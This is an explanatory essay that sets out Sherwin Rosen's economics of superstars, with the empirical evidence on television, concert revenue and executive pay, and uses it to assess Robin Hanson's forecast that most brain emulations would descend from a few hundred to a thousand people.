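# Superstar economics and Robin Hanson's forecast that a few hundred people would be the source of most emulated minds

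## Rosen's theory of why a few sellers can dominate a market

The economics of superstars is the study of markets in which a few sellers make most of the sales and collect most of the income, as in recorded music or film. Sherwin Rosen, a labor economist at the University of Chicago, gave the subject its first formal model in his 1981 article "The Economics of Superstars". The model bears on a forecast about the economy that Hanson (2016) describes in *The Age of Em*, where whole brain emulations, or ems, do nearly all the work. An em is a computer model of one human brain that behaves much as that person would. All the ems descended from one source human, the person whose brain was scanned, form a clan. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports Hanson's forecast that most ems would descend from a few hundred people, perhaps as many as a thousand. Superstar markets look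 like a precedent, since a recording lets one singer take the place of thousands. Hanson's example in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* is an em who trains once as a lawyer and could then become a billion lawyers. Whether the comparison holds depends on what concentrates sales among a few sellers, and on whether the same thing makes those sellers rich.

Rosen began by noting how few people performed full time in some fields. He cited informed opinion that about two hundred comedians worked full time in the United States. Full-time soloists on any one classical instrument numbered only a few hundred, although the market for classical music had never been larger. The best of these performers had very large incomes and earned far more than those of the second rank. Yet Rosen remarked, in a passage quoted in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002),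 that most consumers would struggle to detect more than minor differences between them. Textbook models of competition could not explain the gap in earnings because they assume that every seller's product is the same.

### Buyers and technology

Rosen's explanation relies on both buyers' preferences and technology. Buyers consider sellers imperfect substitutes, so several mediocre performances do not replace one excellent one. Rosen wrote that if a surgeon saves 10 percent more lives than other surgeons, most people would pay a premium of more than 10 percent.

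To get this into a model he used what Schulze, in *Superstars*, calls a convenient modelling trick. Suppose that a listener cares only about the total quality heard, meaning the number of performances multiplied by the quality of each. On that assumption alone, two performances of quality 3 are as good as one of quality 6, and great talent has no special value. But each performance also costs the listener something that has nothing to do with its quality, such as an evening's time. Write p for the ticket price, s for that fixed cost and q for quality. A unit of quality then costs the listener (p + s)/q, and sellers of different quality can all find buyers only if this figure is the same for each of them. Call the common figure v, and the price that a seller of talent q can charge is

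p(q) = vq − s

If v is $10 and s is $20, a performer of quality 2 cannot charge anything, one of quality 3 can charge $10, and one of quality 6 can charge $40. Doubling quality from 3 to 6 quadruples the price because the better performer also saves the listener the $20 cost of a second evening out.

Schulze objects that Rosen assumed without explanation that people prefer one great performance to several lesser ones. The objection is fair, though in many jobs the preference hardly needs explaining. In his MIT lecture slides *Superstars and Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) describes it as an indivisibility, meaning that an employer cannot combine many workers into one super-worker and has to give the chief executive's job to somebody.

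The fact about technology is joint consumption, which means one seller can serve many buyers with the same effort. An author writes a book once, however many people read it. Imperfect substitution by itself makes pay rise faster than talent, but if each seller could serve only a few buyers, the second-best and the two-hundredth-best would still have plenty of work. With joint consumption, they can lose that work to the best seller, because one person buying the best recording doesn't stop anyone else from buying it too.

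### From talent to income

In the model, a performer of talent q decides how many tickets to sell, m, at the going price for that talent. Net revenue, which is the performer's income, equals ticket sales less the cost C(m) of serving that many people:

R(q) = the largest value of p(q)·m − C(m)

When the cost of serving each additional person rises with the audience, a performer earns the most by selling tickets until that cost reaches the ticket price. More talented performers charge more per ticket, so they sell more tickets, and the size of the market, m(q), rises with talent. An extra unit of talent adds v to the price of each of the m(q) tickets, so the slope of R is v·m(q). Because m(q) rises with talent, this slope does too, so R is convex and a small improvement is worth more to a performer who already sells a lot.

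In Rosen's simplest example, s is zero and C(m) = m²/2, so costs rise with the square of the audience. The performer's best choice is m = vq, which gives an income of R = v²q²/2. A performer with twice the talent charges twice as much, sells twice as many tickets and earns four times as much. This is already a mild superstar effect, and McLaughlin (2020) points out in *Sherwin Rosen* that it does not depend on joint consumption.

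Joint consumption comes in when extra buyers cost nothing to serve but spoil the product a little, as a concert loses something when it moves from a hall to a stadium. Let the quality that reaches the audience be

z = q − (m/q)^b

where b sets how fast quality falls as the crowd grows. Dividing by q builds in the idea that better performers hold up better in front of large crowds. With s and all costs at zero, income is v·m·z. The audience that makes it largest is proportional to q^(1 + 1/b), and the income itself to q^(2 + 1/b). When b = 1, twice the talent brings four times the market and eight times the income. McLaughlin reports the version with a square root, b = 1/2, in which a performer with twice the talent earns sixteen times as much.

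More buyers stretch the distribution of earnings further. They push up the price, v, so every performer gains, and the most talented gain most because they sell the most tickets. The higher price also makes it worthwhile for some less talented performers to enter.

Doubling someone's talent is a large change, but Rosen's puzzle was about small ones. In the example with b = 1, a performer who is 1 percent better earns about 3 percent more, and with b = 1/2, about 4 percent more. These differences in pay are larger than the difference in talent, but they are still small. A tiny advantage in talent produces a vast difference in pay only in the model's limiting case.

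### When one seller can serve everyone

If there is no crowding and each extra copy costs nothing or a constant amount, no seller has a reason to stop growing at any particular size, and the most talented one serves the whole market. Clement describes a model by two other economists, Michele Boldrin and David Levine, that reaches the same result gradually. In their model, cheaper reproduction at first raises the pay of all entertainers at the same rate. Further improvements then drive out the least able, until one star has all the customers.

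A star who dominates a market does not necessarily earn a rent, which is what economists call any earnings above the least that would keep a seller in the job. Suppose that someone almost equally good is waiting to enter. If the star's price leaves any margin, the rival can offer nearly the same performance for slightly less and take the audience, so the star can keep every customer only by lowering the price until no rent is left. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, points out the oddity of a star who is enormously popular but earns no more than the poorest of her rivals could make outside the arts. McLaughlin also finds a superstar without rent "fishy", and notes that the result Rosen's article is best known for fails in this case unless there is a gap in talent at the top.

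With a gap, the answer changes. Let the star lead the next-best seller by e units of quality. The runner-up can cut the price as far as the cost of a copy and no further. Buyers will pay the star v·e more than that for the extra quality, on each of the N units the star sells, so the rent is

N × v × e

Suppose again that a performance takes $20 worth of the listener's time, and that copies cost nothing. A star who is 1 percent better than the runner-up can charge 20 cents, which brings in $2,000 from ten thousand listeners or $20 million from a hundred million. As the star's lead shrinks toward zero, so does this rent, but the star still makes 100 percent of the sales. Output can therefore be concentrated in one seller without that seller being highly paid.

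Economists have drawn different conclusions from this. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, concludes that small differences in quality may leave a dominant seller with little profit, whereas Schulze stresses that scale can turn a small but perceptible lead into a very large rent. They are considering different values of N. Adler retells a 1998 example by Lex Borghans and Loek Groot, using two artists and two identical consumers. Each consumer would pay up to $1 for the first artist's work and up to $2 for the second's. While nobody can copy the work, each artist serves one consumer, and they earn $1 and $2. Once copying is free, the better artist serves both consumers but cannot charge more than $1 each, because the other would undercut her. She now makes all the sales instead of half but still earns $2, while her rival earns nothing and the consumers receive the gain.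 With a thousand consumers, the same $1 lead would earn her $1,000, so copying can make a star rich, but only to the extent that her lead and the number of buyers allow.

Top sellers can earn a great deal even when no single seller serves everyone. In the assignment models that Autor teaches, a family that includes Rosen's, each firm hires one top manager, and better managers go to larger firms. A manager's pay depends only on the managers ranked below. The best managers earn a great deal even if talent is continuous, because their pay adds up all the small steps in talent further down the ranking, each multiplied by the size of the firm at that step. A firm that wants the next-best manager must outbid that manager's present employer. In Rosen's limiting case, where one seller serves everyone, the next-best singer has no audience to give up and so nothing to lose by accepting a buyer's offer.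 Autor adds that if there is a jump in talent, whoever ranks above it receives the whole surplus from it.

Perri shows that a few sellers can take most of the revenue even when costs rise with output and buyers treat different qualities as perfect substitutes. One of his examples has 75 ordinary sellers and five stars, each five times as good as an ordinary seller. The stars are about 6 percent of the sellers and take 62.5 percent of the revenue. But a fivefold lead is a large difference in talent, whereas Rosen's theory explains how even a small difference can produce a large gap in earnings.

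The number of stars also depends on how broadly one defines the market. Rosen defined his narrowly, for instance as performances of the same piece. Schulze observes that under the model the world would have two or three film stars of each sex, but there are many more because tastes differ and people like variety.

### Reward by rank

The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook built on Rosen's theory in their 1995 book *The Winner-Take-All Society*, but their idea differs from his. A market is winner-take-all, in their sense, when someone who performs only slightly better than the rest often earns vastly more. Its distinguishing feature is that reward depends mainly on rank. In *Falling Behind*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Frank (2007) compared a farmer, whose pay depends on how much wheat he grows regardless of what his neighbors grow, with a software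 developer, whose pay depends on where buyers rank her program. Once buyers agreed that TurboTax was the best program for filing income tax, its competitors quickly disappeared, although it may have been only slightly better.

Rosen's superstar effect does not require such a contest. In the example with squared costs, every performer keeps an audience, and pay rises smoothly with talent. Rank can also determine pay where nobody serves a mass market. Rosen and Edward Lazear studied this in a 1981 article that treats promotion inside a firm as a tournament. In their account, a chief executive's salary is a prize that keeps everyone in lower positions working hard, which is why a vice-president's salary can triple on promotion to the job even though their productivity does not triple that day.

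The two theories partly agree in the limiting case. Sales depend only on rank, since the best seller wins them all however small its lead in quality, but its income still depends on the size of that lead. TurboTax's developer could have taken the whole market and earned rather little from it if a rival of nearly the same quality had stayed ready to sell for less.

Frank adds that somebody must be free to bid for the best performers, which Rosen's competitive model assumes. Nationally televised games made baseball players far more valuable from the 1950s on, but their salaries hardly grew in real terms for decades because a rule called the reserve clause made each player the property of one team. Salaries rose sharply only after a player successfully challenged the rule in court in 1975.

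### Stars among equals

Adler disagrees with Rosen about talent. In his 1985 article, also called "Stardom and Talent", he argued that many artists are good enough to be stars but most never become one. In his account, a few become stars because people enjoy an artist more the more they know about the artist's work. People learn about an artist by listening, talking to friends and reading the press, and it is easier to find friends who know the artist and press coverage when the artist is popular. Each listener therefore benefits from following the same artists as other listeners. If people first choose at random among equally good artists, one artist will by chance end up with slightly more fans. Others then switch to that artist, and the lead keeps growing.

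Rosen argues that a star who is both popular and rich must be more talented than the rest, because an equally talented competitor would sell the same music for less and the star would be poor. Adler answers that a star can stay rich without being more talented, because fans who switched to a cheaper unknown would no longer share an artist with all the other fans. He also thinks that Rosen's model makes rich and popular stars too rare. An artist with a very large lead in talent would usually do best to charge a high price to a few buyers, so only a lead of the right size brings both a mass audience and a fortune. This second argument seems weaker, since a lead of 1 percent is enough to bring both in a large enough market.

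Borghans and Groot argued against Adler that artists of equal talent would all spend money on promotion to become the star, and that this spending would use up the star's income. Adler replies that when there are many contenders, each has a small chance of winning and so spends little. If a hundred equally talented artists compete for $10 million, none of them should spend more than $100,000, and the winner keeps at least $9.9 million. The hundred together may still spend the entire $10 million, so Adler's reply explains how the star can stay rich, but the contenders may gain nothing on average.

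Asking listeners who is better would not settle the dispute, because they know the star's work well and hardly know the unknown's. On Adler's account, that familiarity alone makes the star sound better. But his mechanism has a clear limit. Adler notes that people do not choose a plumber for being popular, and that equally good plumbers get equal amounts of work.

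## What measured superstar markets show

Rosen's theory is hard to test directly because nobody can measure whether one singer has twice the talent of another. But economists can test its prediction that when a new technology lets performers reach many more people, the best paid gain most, while performers in the middle lose work and some leave the profession.

### Television and local stars

*Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) offers the closest thing to an experiment, using the spread of television across the United States. Before television, a successful entertainer usually played to a few hundred people at a time, and a local station offered an audience about ten times as large. Early stations had to film most shows live and near their antenna, so a new station mainly helped performers who already worked in the area. The federal government chose which places got stations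 first based on fixed characteristics such as population, so a station's arrival did not depend on how local entertainers were doing.

Koenig followed actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers through the censuses of 1940 to 1970 in 722 local labor markets. He compared how their pay changed where television stations opened with how it changed over the same years where none did. Without a station, about 4 percent of entertainers earned enough to be in the top 1 percent of all American wage earners. One local station raised that to about 8 percent. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles grew by about half, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and more entertainers had low pay.

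Television also reduced the employment of entertainers by about 13 percent in places that could receive a signal, though the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 1 to 25 percent.

In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission found an error in the model it used to keep stations from interfering with one another, and it stopped issuing licenses for four years. Koenig used this freeze as a check and found no change in top pay or employment in places that had been next in line for a station. The second check was videotape, which from 1956 let producers film in one place and broadcast everywhere. The effect of local stations on top pay then disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist who had been a star on a Los Angeles station, failed to become famous nationally and reportedly went back to teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

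Koenig's study is strong evidence that a larger audience can raise top pay and remove middling jobs, but weaker evidence of how few people end up with the work. The census recorded high incomes only up to a ceiling, so Koenig could not measure how much more the biggest stars earned than others in the top 1 percent. Also, about 60 percent of the future television stars he traced in the 1940 census were already in the top tenth of earners.

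### Concert revenue

Princeton economist Alan Krueger measured how concert revenue is split among performers. Econlib (2007) gives the shares he and Marie Connolly calculated for 1982 and 2003, and Media Confidential (2019) gives his worldwide figures for 2017. Subtracting one share from another shows what happened to performers below the top 1 percent.

| Performers, ranked by revenue | 1982 | 2003 | 2017 |
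|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 26% | 56% | 60% |
| Next 4 percent | 36% | 28% | 25% |
| Remaining 95 percent | 38% | 16% | 15% |

In 1982 the average performer in the top 1 percent took in 65 times as much as the average performer in the bottom 95 percent. By 2017 the ratio was 380. The 4 percent between these groups also lost share, so even very successful acts fell behind the top 1 percent.

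The cause is less clear. Media Confidential attributes the change to music streaming, but 30 of the 34 percentage points that the top 1 percent gained had come by 2003, before Spotify existed. Rising ticket prices are another possible cause. The average price of a concert ticket rose by 82 percent from 1996 to 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17 percent. Krueger (2005), in *The Economics of Real Superstars*, considered five explanations for the rise in ticket prices, including stronger superstar effects. He tentatively preferred the explanation that performers had a reason to keep tickets cheap when concerts helped to sell albums, and that file sharing and CD copying weakened that reason. The acts that sold the most albums may then have had the most room to raise prices, which would increase their share of revenue even if they played to no more people than before. A reader at Econlib commented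 that older bands could now charge hundreds of dollars a ticket, and that attendance might look less unequal than revenue.

The data may also leave out small acts. This could bias the figures in either direction, because including those acts would raise total revenue but also increase the number of acts in the top 1 percent. Still, coverage would have to change a lot to produce a rise from 26 to 60 percent.

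### Talent and luck

Concert revenue cannot settle the dispute between Rosen and Adler, because a market would look equally concentrated whether its stars were slightly better or only slightly luckier at the start. Separating the two explanations would require running the same market several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs and download any they liked. The researchers chose little-known bands, and two experts on popular music recognized none of them.

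One group of listeners saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in this independent group. They divided the other listeners at random among eight separate "worlds", in which every song started with no downloads. These listeners also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order with the download counts beside them. In the second, the most downloaded song appeared at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

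In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and inequality was greater in the second run. The results also became less predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts's example in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (2007) is the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th in quality but finished first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five. If quality had made no difference, its chance would have been about 10 percent, so both quality and luck mattered a good deal.

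Some of this variation could be noise. The first run averaged about 830 downloads per world, or about 17 per song, so a few downloads could move a song many places in the middle of the ranking. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into random halves, each about the size of one world. The halves differed less from each other than the worlds did, so chance differences in who took part do not explain the whole effect.

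The download counts could also mislead people. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters reversed the popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising, reviews and conversation add to it. Their songs were free, however, so the experiment could not test Rosen's argument that a star needs more talent to stay rich. That argument depends on rivals charging less.

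Earlier attempts to test the theory on real record sales were less conclusive. Schulze describes work by William Hamlen, who measured the harmonic richness of 115 singers' voices and compared it with their sales. Richer voices sold more, but sales rose less than in proportion to quality, the opposite of a superstar effect. Schulze objects that vocal richness is a poor measure of talent in popular music, and Bob Dylan's career supports him. Kee Chung and Raymond Cox looked at gold records from 1958 to 1989 instead. They found that the share of performers with exactly i gold records followed the formula

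f(i) = 1/(i(i + 1))

Half of the performers with any gold records had only one, a sixth had two and a twelfth had three. The same pattern arises if buyers tend to pick whatever earlier buyers picked, even when every performer is equally talented. Chung and Cox concluded that stardom was a matter of luck. Schulze replied that a preference for quality, combined with varied tastes, could produce the same pattern.

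### Work that needs the worker's time

Surgery, teaching and plumbing have no equivalent of a recording. Suppose the best surgeon in a city can perform 300 operations a year and the city needs 3,000. She can charge her patients more, but nine patients in ten must still go to someone else, however much better she is.

Koenig repeated his comparison for occupations of this kind (physicians, engineers, managers and service professionals) and found that a new television station made no difference to how many of them reached the top 1 percent of earners. He ran the test mainly to check that places with stations were not simply booming. Rosen's theory also predicts this result, since television did not let a physician treat more patients. The test does not measure how much physicians differ in skill, or how unequally patients divide among them.

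Chief executives are a more awkward case, because each runs one firm at a time and the best paid still earn enormous amounts. In a 2008 version of the assignment model, Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, assume that a better executive raises a firm's value by a certain percentage, which makes the same talent worth more dollars to a larger firm. Gabaix (2016), in *Power Laws in Economics*, gives the resulting rule for pay, with the exponents set to match the data:

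pay = D × (S*)^(2/3) × S^(1/3)

Here S is the value of the executive's firm, S* is the value of a typical large firm, and D depends on how scarce talent is. A firm eight times the typical size pays its chief executive twice as much as a typical firm does. If every firm becomes eight times larger, every chief executive's pay rises eightfold, because rival employers can also bid more. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American companies and the pay of their chief executives both rose about sixfold, as the rule predicts.

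Gabaix and Landier then used pay to infer differences in talent. In their calculation for 2004, the 250th-largest company was worth $25 billion, and its chief executive earned about $8.3 million. Replacing that person for a year with the best executive in the country would have raised the company's value by only 0.016 percent, or about $4 million. Yet in the model the best executive earns roughly $52 million, which is 530 percent more than the chief executive of the 250th-largest company.

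The 530 percent is probably too high. That figure is based on the largest company being 250 times the size of the 250th-largest, which would have made it worth more than $6 trillion, far above any company's value at the time. If the largest were 20 times the size, its chief executive would still earn about 2.7 times as much as the chief executive of the 250th-largest, despite a tiny difference in talent.

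The estimate's weak point is that Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay and never observed it. They defend its small size by arguing that if a $25 billion company declines to pay an extra $25 million for a better executive, its board must expect that person to add less than 0.1 percent to its value. This argument holds only if boards hire in the owners' interest. Critics argue that executives exploit weak boards to overpay themselves, in which case pay is a poor guide to talent. Gabaix and Landier answer that for overpayment to explain the whole increase since 1980, the average chief executive would have to be "stealing" about 80 percent of their pay, which they find implausible. Their model also assumes that firms compete for outside candidates, and it fits badly where they do not. They suggest this is one reason American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and Japanese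 pay failed to keep up with the rise in company values during the 1980s.

The model fit later American data better. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that firm value fell by 17 percent and executive pay by 28 percent between 2007 and 2009. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent.

Executives' pay is very unequal, but their work is spread across many people. Five hundred companies need five hundred chief executives, so the 250th-best executive has a job even though better candidates exist. Sales in music and broadcasting are concentrated among a few performers because one performance can serve many buyers, whereas a firm needs most of its chief executive's time.

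### Sellers below the top

Even in concentrated markets, many lesser sellers keep working. By Koenig's central estimate, television eliminated about one in eight entertainers' jobs. Oi (2018), in *Superstars, Economics of*, notes that less talented sellers must charge lower prices to survive, and that varied tastes also help them.

Many performers earn very little from performing. In an excerpt from his book *Rockonomics*, published in Outlook Business' *Scaling peaks*, Krueger calls this long tail of performers "long and lonely". In slides on the music business, Krueger (2018) reports that among musicians who earned anything from playing live, the median income from it ranged from $4,000 to $10,000, depending on the genre.

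## Hanson's forecast and the argument for it

In a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described an em plumber who splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off and remembers working only two hours a day for years, although the copies together do 2,000 hours of plumbing each day. Copying would let one plumber serve thousands of customers, as recording did for singers, even though every job would still take a worker's time.

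### How many people

Hanson has put the number of source humans at a few hundred in some places and at a thousand in others. In the 2012 talk he suggested that most ems might come from "maybe 300 humans". He said a few hundred in interviews with Klein (*Q&A With Robin Hanson*, 2016) and Horgan (*When Simulations Replace Reality*). But in the book's opening summary he writes that most ems are copies of the thousand humans best suited to em jobs, and on the book's website he forecasts that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans.

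These figures are compatible. If the 300 largest clans contain most ems, so do the 1,000 largest, so the book's version is the safer forecast. Counting wages instead of ems also changes little, because Hanson expects nearly equal pay. The main difference comes from speed, since the cost of running an em rises in proportion to how fast it runs. A manager who thinks ten times as fast as a colleague needs about ten times the hardware, and so accounts for a larger share of total wages.

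The forecast is about shares of the emulated population, so it does not limit how many people could have their brains scanned. *Reason* describes the few hundred or thousand as the only people uploaded, but Hanson also expects less common clans, and he expects members of the large clans to discriminate against them. *Reason* reviewed the 2016 hardback, so the range goes back to the first edition. The revised 2018 paperback added four sections and 18 percent more text, and the website that offers it still gives the figure of 1,000. Hanson mentions neither Rosen nor superstars in his chapter summaries there. His precedent for clan sizes is the market for consumer products, where a few firms make most of the sales.

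### The contract lawyer

Hanson said on Future Thinkers' *FTP030* that he first wrote about the subject during Christmas vacation in the first year of his doctorate, when he tried to apply the basic economics he had just learned. The result was *If Uploads Come First* (1994). In it he imagined an upload, his word at the time for an em, who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care either way about having copies of herself.

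An uploaded contract lawyer would agree to be copied if she expected the copy's life to be worth living. The copy could borrow the price of its artificial brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. She would therefore keep making copies until pay fell to the lowest level she would accept. Many uploads might reject this reasoning, but a few who accepted it would be enough to bring the wage for contract lawyers down to roughly the least that any of them would work for. More contract lawyers would then be working than before, but many of the previous ones would have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those working would be copies of one upload.

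In this version, the winner must be willing to work for low pay as well as able. Being early could matter too. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, or if cheap computers let the first uploads run very fast and gain experience. That head start would concentrate work among even fewer people than he now forecasts. He still mentioned such an advantage in 2012, but productivity has since become his main reason for expecting a few people to dominate.

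### The argument in four premises

1. Once someone has scanned a person's brain and trained the em, another worker with the same skills costs little more than the hardware to run it.
2. Employers choose the most productive em they can get for each job.
3. A clan can train one em and then copy it, so the cost of training hardly rises with the number of workers.
4. Competition removes firms and clans that rely on less productive ems.

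Cheap copying would end the scarcity that now makes skilled people expensive. In a passage of the book quoted at Econlib, Hanson argues that the most skilled ems could be as plentiful as any others, so most of the extra pay for being smarter or healthier would disappear. If employers now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more, employers of ems would hire relatively more lawyers.

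Hardware costs explain why employers would be so selective. A less able human can compete by accepting lower pay, but an em cannot work for less than the cost of its hardware unless someone subsidizes it. That cost is the same whichever em runs on the hardware. Suppose it is $100 a day, and the best em completes 103 tasks a day while the runner-up completes 100. If both work for the cost of their hardware, a task costs about 97 cents from the best em and $1 from the runner-up. An employer who can get unlimited copies of the best em has no reason to hire the runner-up.

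Hanson describes this competition as selecting from all seven to ten billion people, so that the typical em would be as elite as a Nobel Prize winner or an Olympic gold medalist. He also expects that some ems might be "open source", meaning they would let anyone copy them and do almost any job for the price of their hardware. Other ems could then charge extra only for being better than these.

Training gives large clans a further advantage. A course that costs $1 million adds $1 to the cost of each worker in a clan that makes a million copies, and $1,000 in a clan that makes only a thousand. Hanson also expects clans to prefer training with widely varying results, because a clan can train several copies in different ways and then copy only the most successful.

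Firms could also expand by copying a whole team that works well together, which would let them quickly replace less efficient rivals. Hanson assumes many buyers and sellers and little regulation. He accepts that strong global controls on copying could prevent the outcome he forecasts, but he thinks they would require intrusive surveillance.

### Why many clans and not one

The premises imply that a few clans would do most of the work in any one job type, but not that the same clan would win in every job type. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, just as a few firms now dominate each product category. In another passage of the book quoted at Econlib, he reasons that a clan needs many members to supply a very large labor market, so large clans would tend to do mass-market jobs and smaller ones would more often fill niches.

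Hanson also thinks ems would find it odd to work alongside copies of themselves, so a team would usually have no more than one member from each clan. In 1994 he wrote that copies of one person think alike, which could put a large family of them at a disadvantage in creative work. The same uniformity might help in contract law, where customers value a known reputation.

Familiarity would limit the number of clans. Ems might prefer to deal with a few hundred types of people they had come to know well over a lifetime, as foragers dealt mainly with people they knew. An em from an unfamiliar clan would then have trouble finding work even if it were slightly more productive.

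None of this yields an exact number. If three clans shared each occupation and no clan worked in more than one, 300 clans would cover only 100 occupations. Hanson's figure therefore holds only if there are few types of job or if successful clans work in many of them. He does expect some clans to work in many, since an adult em could retrain for a trade that no em had experience in.

### The sizes of clans

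Hanson describes inequality between groups with a tail exponent, α. The number of groups larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). Each time group size doubles, the number of people living in groups of about that size changes by a factor of

2^(1 − α)

When α is 2, this factor is one half, so most people belong to small groups. When α is 1, people are spread evenly across the scales, with as many in groups of one to two million as in groups of one to two thousand. When α is ½, the number of people rises by about 41 percent with each doubling of group size, and most people belong to a few of the largest groups.

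Hanson puts the exponent at about 2 for families and about 1 for cities, nations and firms. He expects em clans to replace families and to have an exponent below 1. He argues that relatives today mostly succeed or fail separately, whereas a clan could share a reputation and govern itself as a unit.

His evidence for exponents below 1 comes from a study of 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods. In 83 percent of the product categories with a statistically significant estimate, the exponent was below 1, so a few brands had most of the sales. No brand had more than 75 percent of sales. The study left out every brand with a share under 1 percent, and shoppers choosing sporting goods may behave differently from employers choosing workers, so the study only loosely supports a forecast about labor.

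With an exponent of ½, the second-largest group is a quarter the size of the largest, the third is a ninth, and so on, which gives the largest about 61 percent of the total. That fits Hanson's picture of a single occupation, where a few clans do most of the work, but not his picture of the whole economy, where he thinks no clan would have more than about a third of all ems. He points out that firms have exponents of about ½ within a product category but about 1 overall, and suggests that firms do badly when they handle too many kinds of product. If clans also did badly from handling too many kinds of work, their overall exponent would be close to 1 too.

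The forecast could still be roughly right in that case. With an exponent of exactly 1, the second-largest clan is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is one-third the size, and so on. If there were a million clans, the top thousand would then have 52 percent of all ems, and the top 300 would have 44 percent. These shares depend on how many small clans survive. If each of ten billion people founded a clan, the top thousand would have only about 32 percent.

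Hanson expects the largest clans to slowly gain a larger share of both jobs and capital during the em era. In the book's chapter *Variations*, he says this would happen partly because engineers would discover more useful tweaks to em minds and employers would learn which clans were best at which jobs. Some clans' capital would also grow faster than others' by chance.

### The best of ten billion

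How much better would the best clan be than the next? Hanson worked out an answer in Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best*, a draft of new text for the paperback. He assumes that productivity at a task follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and he treats ten billion people as independent draws from it. On average, the best of them would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. The second would be about 0.147 standard deviations behind the best, and the third another 0.075 behind the second. Writing σ for the standard deviation of the logarithm of productivity gives

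best ÷ median = e^(6.4σ)

best ÷ second = e^(0.147σ)

Hanson uses the distribution of wages to estimate how much productivity varies between people. He concludes that the best person in the world at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3 percent more productive than the second-best and 5 percent more than the third. Those results imply a σ of about 0.235. The table shows how the results change with other values of σ.

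| σ | Best compared with median | Lead over second | Lead over third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 times | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.235 | 4.5 times | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 25 times | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| 1 | 600 times | 15.8% | 24.9% |

Doubling σ squares the ratio of the best person's productivity to the median but only about doubles the best person's lead over the second-best. Even when the best person is hundreds of times as productive as the median, the second-best is not far behind.

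Wages are a doubtful guide to σ. If pay rises faster than talent, as it does in Rosen's model, then productivity is less unequal than wages are, and the best clan's lead is smaller than Hanson's figure. But he gives two reasons why the lead could be larger. Employers would want to scan only people in a certain age range, which reduces the number of candidates and slightly widens the gaps between the best. More importantly, many human traits have thicker tails than a bell curve, so the gaps between the most exceptional people may be larger than he calculated.

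### Rich clans and poorly paid ems

Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities by the time a thousand scanned humans are competing for jobs and a thousand useful mental tweaks are available. The best em could still earn a premium, which under the strongest competition between clans would equal the difference between its productivity and the second-best clan's.

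In Rosen's theory, the same rule limits a star's income when one seller can serve everyone, but the star keeps the whole premium. A clan's premium comes from millions of jobs, each done by a different em. Suppose an em's hardware costs $10 a day and each member of the best clan earns 3 percent more than that. Each em then has an extra 30 cents a day. A clan of a billion workers would receive an extra $300 million a day, although no member would earn much above the cost of existing.

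Hanson expresses the premium as time off. If ems are most productive when they work 70 hours a week, members of the best clan could take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day and still match the output of the second-best. If the two best clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, members of the best could take about 30 extra minutes a day and members of the second-best about 10. Hanson also considers a case in which incomes at the top differ as much as the fortunes of the world's richest people, each of whom has recently been about 10 percent richer than the next. The best workers could then take roughly an extra hour a day. He settles on an estimate of two to six extra minutes of leisure per hour of work.

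All these figures assume that members of a clan do not compete with one another on wages. A commenter at Overcoming Bias doubted that they could avoid it. The commenter argued that owners would rent any available hardware to the highest bidder, and that a copy that would otherwise cease to exist would offer nearly everything it could earn. One defector willing to work for a cent less than the clan's wage could take the job and make copies of itself. Other copies would have to match the offer, and they would keep underbidding one another until wages equaled the hardware cost.

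Hanson replied that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing in exchange for a fraction of their wages. An em could make a copy to take a new job only if the copy agreed to pay that fraction, so the copy could not accept a wage that covered only its hardware. Clans without such contracts could not recover their fixed costs and would go bankrupt, leaving only the clans that had contracts.

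The commenter answered that no contract enforces itself, and asked what a copy facing deletion would have to lose by breaking one. Hanson's reply shows that clans would have a strong reason to want enforceable contracts, but not that they could enforce them against a defector whose training the clan had already funded. His 1994 paper contains a partial remedy. Lenders could refuse credit to any upload if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted. That would give the rest of the family a reason to police its members, but it would work poorly against a copy that needed no loan or had escaped to another jurisdiction.

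Even a clan that kept its premium might not spend it on its workers. Another exchange in the comments was about a clan that needs to learn a new technology. The cheapest method might be to have one member learn it and then replace all the others with copies of that member. Ems who had inherited a human wish to survive would vote against this, so the most efficient clans might be those whose members had little influence over decisions. Hanson thought that such similar members could control their clan unusually well, but he agreed that it was not obvious how clans would use a surplus.

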